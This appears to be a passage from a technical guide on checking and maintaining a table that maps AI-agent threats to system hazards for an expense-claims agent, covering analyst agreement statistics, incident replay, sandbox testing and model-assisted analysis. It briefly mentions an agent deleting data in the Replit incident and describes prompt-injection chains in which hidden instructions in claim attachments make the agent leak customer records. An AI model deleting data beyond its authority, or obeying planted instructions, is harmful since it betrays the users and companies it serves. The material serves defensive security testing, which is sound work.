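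Scoring a threat list against another threat list mainly tests how well it covers attacks. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to reason like an adversary and to explain how each threat differs from those to a single, stateless model. A low score can therefore reveal attacks that a catalogue lacks, but a high score is little evidence that it covers hazards such as full disks and blurred receipts. The individual attacks within the 193 items are more useful to an analyst than the percentages. For example, approval workflows are one of OWASP's strengths in the study, but none of its seventeen definitions describes the Friday-evening timeout that Nguyen and colleagues list under that topic. An analyst who suspects a gap should search the 193 items for the specific attack before writing a new entry.

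## Checking the table and keeping it current

Every link in a crosswalk depends on judgement, so a neat, full table can still be wrong. A reviewer who didn't build the table can check whether a second analyst gets the same links, whether the table would have predicted a real incident, and whether its chains work in a copy of the system.

### Having two analysts fill it in

The second analyst should fill in an empty grid without seeing the first analyst's links, using the same catalogue edition, threat scenarios and hazard analysis. Each analyst enters either an unsafe control action or a dash in every cell. The reviewer should calculate the analysts' agreement before they discuss their answers with each other, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

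The expense agent's original grid has 36 cells, and the first analyst marked ten links. Suppose the second marks nine. This analyst takes the broader reading of T6, under which every hidden instruction counts, and so adds T6–H3 and T6–H4. But the second analyst doesn't think of T1–H2, T1–H3 or T10–H3, which the first had added to OWASP's examples. They have seven links in common:

| | Second analyst: link | Second analyst: no link | Total |
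|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: link | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| First analyst: no link | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The raw agreement is the share of cells in which they gave the same answer:

(7 + 24) / 36 = 31/36 = 86%

This figure makes the table look more reliable than it is, because 24 of the 31 matching cells are empty. A second analyst who put a dash in every cell would still agree with the first on 26 of the 36, or 72%.

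Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each marked links at their usual rate. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

*p*ₑ = (10/36 × 9/36) + (26/36 × 27/36) = 0.069 + 0.542 = 0.611

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.861 − 0.611) / (1 − 0.611) = 0.64

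The lazy analyst would get a kappa of 0. The reviewer can also ignore the cells that both analysts left empty and calculate agreement on links alone:

(2 × 7) / (10 + 9) = 14/19 = 74%

Agreement on links is the easiest of these figures to compare between tables of different sizes. If the company added eight threat entries and both analysts left all 32 new cells empty, raw agreement would rise to 93% and kappa to 0.69, but agreement on links would stay at 74%.

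None of these figures is a good pass mark. With only 36 cells, a rough 95% interval for the kappa runs from 0.35 to 0.93. The list of disagreements is more useful. The two about T6 come from different readings of one definition, which the analysts can settle in a sentence. In the other three, one analyst missed a chain, so the second analyst should read the first's reasons and try to refute them.

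The reviewer should also compare the unsafe control actions in the seven shared cells. Both analysts may link T6 to H1, one because the agent approves a false claim (U1) and the other because it doesn't send a large claim to a reviewer (U3). That would count as agreement in the grid, although the two chains may need different controls.

After the comparison, the team should check all twelve links that either analyst found. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied another method of finding risks in whole systems. Individual participants did poorly, but pooling their analyses improved validity significantly. Experts also thought some of the apparent false alarms might be credible risks.

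### Published agreement figures

Published figures for security mappings give a rough standard, although the ones below don't come from tables that join threats to hazards. The closest comparison is *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which links attack techniques to tasks that protect the software supply chain. The techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Two researchers independently judged 437 possible links and disagreed on 26, for a kappa of 0.85.

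That is better than the expense agent's 0.64, but Hamer and colleagues had an easier job because they judged only pairs that had already turned up in a manual reading of incident reports and in at least one other search. They had earlier searched for links in four ways: following chains of published mappings, asking a language model, going through ATT&CK's own mitigations, and reading incident reports. Agreement between the four was only 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means agreement no better than chance. People may therefore agree well about a shortlist even when different search methods produce very different shortlists.

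Other agreement figures also depend on the task. For *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers checked 147 existing links to ATT&CK techniques and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67. *CTI2TTP* (2026), where annotators labelled sentences with techniques, reports 0.74 and 0.76 for two datasets. In *AnnoCTR* (2024), annotators had to find the techniques in whole documents, and their lists agreed by only 54% on average. That figure uses the same formula as agreement on links alone, so it can be compared directly with the 74% for the expense agent. The annotators had little time for training, and *AnnoCTR* suggests that more training would have helped.

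By these standards, the expense agent's two analysts did reasonably well. They still disagreed about five of the twelve links that either found, which matters if one of the five is the only route to a serious loss. They could also agree on something false, for example if both relied on an outdated description of the payments role.

### Replaying an incident

To test the table against events that neither analyst made up, the reviewer chooses a real incident involving a similar agent, lists the events in order, and looks for a row that describes the same sequence. The dates in the analyst column show whether the row existed before the team heard of the incident. Incidents described in the catalogue, such as the Replit deletion, make weak tests because the analysts probably read about them while filling in the table.

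Suppose the expense team hasn't yet used EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot through hidden instructions in an email. In the expense system, the hidden instructions would arrive in an attachment to a claim. According to the T2 row, the agent follows them and customer records leave the company (H2). But the row covers only records that leave by email. The table's reviewer should ask whether they could leave another way, for example in the web address of an image that loads automatically on a claims reviewer's screen. If they could, the recipient allow-list doesn't close H2, and the table needs another row.

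If no row matches the incident, the system may lack a component that the incident required. In that case, the reviewer checks that the table records the component as absent. If the same kind of incident could happen in this system, the table has a gap.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used a similar test for threat-modelling tools. They took two deliberately vulnerable applications, with 7 and 63 known vulnerabilities, and gave each tool only diagrams and descriptions. Their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model, covered all 7 vulnerabilities in the first application and 58 in the second. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool covered 4 and 35. The 58 combines two configurations that covered 54 and 52 separately, so part of ThreMoLIA's lead comes from having a second attempt.

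Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have received a perfect score. Replays have the same weakness, since a crosswalk that links everything to everything will predict every incident. The reviewer should count a prediction only if the preconditions and the unsafe control action match as well, and should report the total number of rows next to the number of successful predictions.

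Matching by threat number is also unreliable. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, checked OWASP's separate list for language models against incident records. They classified 46 agent incidents that OWASP had collected and reproduced only 26% of the labels. In their main collection, three language models voted on the category of each incident. About 93% of the labels for prompt injection were right, but only 13% of those for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings were.

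Experts can also disagree about what caused an accident. In Hulme and Stanton's *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, 30 expert analysts tried three methods, and all three were only weakly to moderately reliable. Analysts agreed significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST, which is based on the same accident theory as STPA. It is therefore worth having two people replay an important incident separately.

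### Trying chains in a test copy

A test copy of the expense system needs the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the real one, but should use invented customer records and a mailbox the team controls. The team probably can't test every row, so it should try at least one chain for each loss, a random selection of the others, and a few cells with dashes, since a dash can be wrong too.

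The tester should write down the expected result before each attempt, because otherwise an unexpected result can go unnoticed. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) used this approach to evaluate a scanner against OWASP's list for language models. The scanner raised no unexpected alarms, but three expected alarms didn't occur. Inspection showed that the attacks in those three cases had failed, so the error was in the predictions rather than the scanner.

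For the T2 row, the tester submits the fake hotel invoice and follows it through the system. If the invented records arrive in the test mailbox, the chain works in this configuration, although one success doesn't show how often it would work. If they don't arrive, the meaning depends on where the attempt stopped:

| Where it stopped | What that shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the attachment | Nothing about the chain | Repair the test |
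| The agent read the instruction and ignored it | This wording failed on this model | Record the attempt and keep the row |
| A filter removed the instruction | The filter catches this wording | Try other wordings, then repeat with the filter off |
| The email tool refused the address | The precondition "accepts any address" may be false | Check the tool's settings and close the row if they confirm it |

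Only the last result can refute the link. An agent that ignores an instruction may follow it when the wording changes, whereas the email tool applies a rule that somebody can read.

Suppose the agent ignores the invoice 50 times out of 50. If its true failure rate were *p* and the attempts were independent, the chance of 50 harmless results would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so the test can't rule out failure rates below 5.8% with the usual 95% confidence. At a 5.8% failure rate, 1,000 such invoices would cause about 58 leaks. The 5.8% limit also doesn't apply if an attacker rewrites the invoice. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* therefore also measures how often defences block reworded versions of the same attacks.

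The team can check some preconditions without running the agent. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code and works out what its tools can access and send out. In 43 real agents, the program found 123 paths that could let someone run code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each one exists in the code. It also found about 1,800 other paths of medium to high impact. The researchers wrote working attacks for ten of the findings. The rest have no demonstrated attack but may still be exploitable. ACaM labels code it can't interpret as "unknown", which would also be a good entry for a crosswalk's evidence column.

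### Using language models as helpers

Filling in and checking a crosswalk is tedious, so many teams will want a language model to help. A model can quickly propose unsafe control actions and links, but the evidence that its proposals are correct is weaker than some headline figures make it appear.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for the aircraft brake example in the *STPA Handbook*. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful. Earlier studies they cite found that about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

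Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook in training. The grading also seems generous. The prompt included hazards from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards instead of the brakes. One was about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues also used the model to identify which hazards lead to which losses, for 75 pairs from five of the handbook's systems. It found every link in the handbook, but in the radiation therapy example only half of the links it proposed were in the handbook. In the military aviation example, the published percentages imply that it linked all 21 pairs, which would guarantee that it missed none. Some of the extra links are reasonable, such as one between unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical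 injury, so they are worth reading as suggestions.

GPT-4o is an old model by now. Newer work on automated threat mapping is mixed:

- Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested models on sorting threats to 5G networks into the six STRIDE types. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modelling.
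- *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that models can greatly reduce analysts' workload but still have trouble mapping reports to ATT&CK techniques.
- Santra and colleagues planted vulnerable paths in agents' code to see how well ACaM could reconstruct them. It scored 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best method that used a language model alone.

ACaM combines a language model with conventional code analysis, and the model can't override what the code analysis has established. The model can raise the sensitivity label on a channel, for example from "internal" to "secret", but never lower it. A similar rule would suit a crosswalk, where a model could propose new links but only a person could delete one or decide that an entry is irrelevant.

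*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the tools that use language models for STPA. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or change models without notice. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, which is indirect prompt injection against the safety team. The paper's own tool creates a slot for every command and every type of unsafe control action, so the model can't skip one unnoticed. It also logs each call and won't export a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer writes a reason.

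These measures make a tool's work easier to check, but they don't make all models equally thorough. Given the same description and instructions, one model listed 48 unsafe control actions and another listed 248. Tetteh and colleagues did not have safety experts score the results, so nobody knows how many of the extra 200 were useful. They also report that an earlier finding about their coverage measure disappeared when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

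After two people have filled in the grid independently, a model can usefully look for chains that both missed, and a person can check each suggestion against the system's settings. Two runs of the same model can't replace the two analysts, because the runs tend to miss the same things and will probably agree too often. The row for an accepted suggestion should record the model's version, the prompt, and the name of the person who accepted it.

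### When to revise the table

A crosswalk describes one version of a system, so a change can make a correct row wrong. The team doesn't have to redo the whole table each time if it knows which rows depend on what has changed:

| Change | Rows to check |
|---|---|
| New catalogue edition | All new entries, and every row whose entry has a new definition |
| New tool, or new code in an old one | Every "component absent" record, and rows with tools that share data with it |
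| New or wider permission | Rows that name the permission, and dashes that depended on its limits |
| New model or prompt | Every row whose evidence includes a test of the agent's behaviour |
| New loss | Every hazard, and every unmapped entry |
| New hazard | Every threat entry, since the grid gains a column |

A new edition can remove entries as well as add them. According to Lambros and Wilson, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language models folds four narrower risks into broader entries. A row that cites a folded entry should keep the old identifier next to the new one, as merged rows do.

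New tools need the widest search because two tools that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. Santra and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that fetches news and another that synchronises the user's preferences. The news tool stores its access token in memory that both tools share, and the other sends everything in that memory to an outside server. Neither tool's description mentions this. Checking only the rows for the new tool would miss this interaction.

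The team also has to watch for changes that nobody announces. Santra and colleagues cite research that found tools' descriptions differed from their code in 10% to 13% of cases, so an unchanged description doesn't prove that a tool still does the same thing. Tetteh and colleagues point out that suppliers can also update hosted models without notice. The team should repeat a few of its tests on a fixed schedule, perhaps every month, even if nothing seems to have changed.

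When the model changes, the losses, the hazards and any preconditions that depend only on a tool's settings stay the same. The team should keep each row's old test results with the old model's name and mark the row "untested on the current model". If a narrower permission makes the scenario in a row impossible, the team should mark the row closed instead of deleting it.

Each version of the table should list what changed. Hamer and colleagues do this well. Their version history gives the date of each version and the editions of both lists, and it shows that version 1.1 neither removed nor modified existing links. However, they left an old total in one passage, which gives 94 as the number of attack techniques covered by version 1.1, while the history and the results give 136. Generating totals from the table's rows would prevent this.

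### Warning signs

A reviewer with only an hour can look for these signs before calculating anything:

| Warning sign | Likely explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry leads to every loss | The analyst asked whether harm was imaginable, or joined two short tables | Pick three links and ask for the preconditions |
| No entry is unmapped | Somebody wrote the losses to fit the catalogue, or forced the last few links | Ask which losses the team added after reading the catalogue |
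| Several rows give the same reason | The analyst copied it, or a model wrote it | Swap the scenarios and see whether the reason still reads well |
| Every cause has an attacker | The team never searched from the hazards | Ask what happens when an honest user makes a mistake |
| No command is late or missing | The analyst considered only what the agent does | Pick one command and ask who would notice its absence |
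| Evidence says "tested" without a model version or date | Nobody can tell whether the result still applies | Ask for the log of one test |
| The team reports only raw agreement | Empty cells make up most of the figure | Recalculate it for links alone |
| The two analysts agree on everything | They worked together, or counted after their discussion | Ask for both original grids |
| The agent has new tools but the table has no new rows | Nobody owns the table | Compare its date with the latest change to the agent's permissions |
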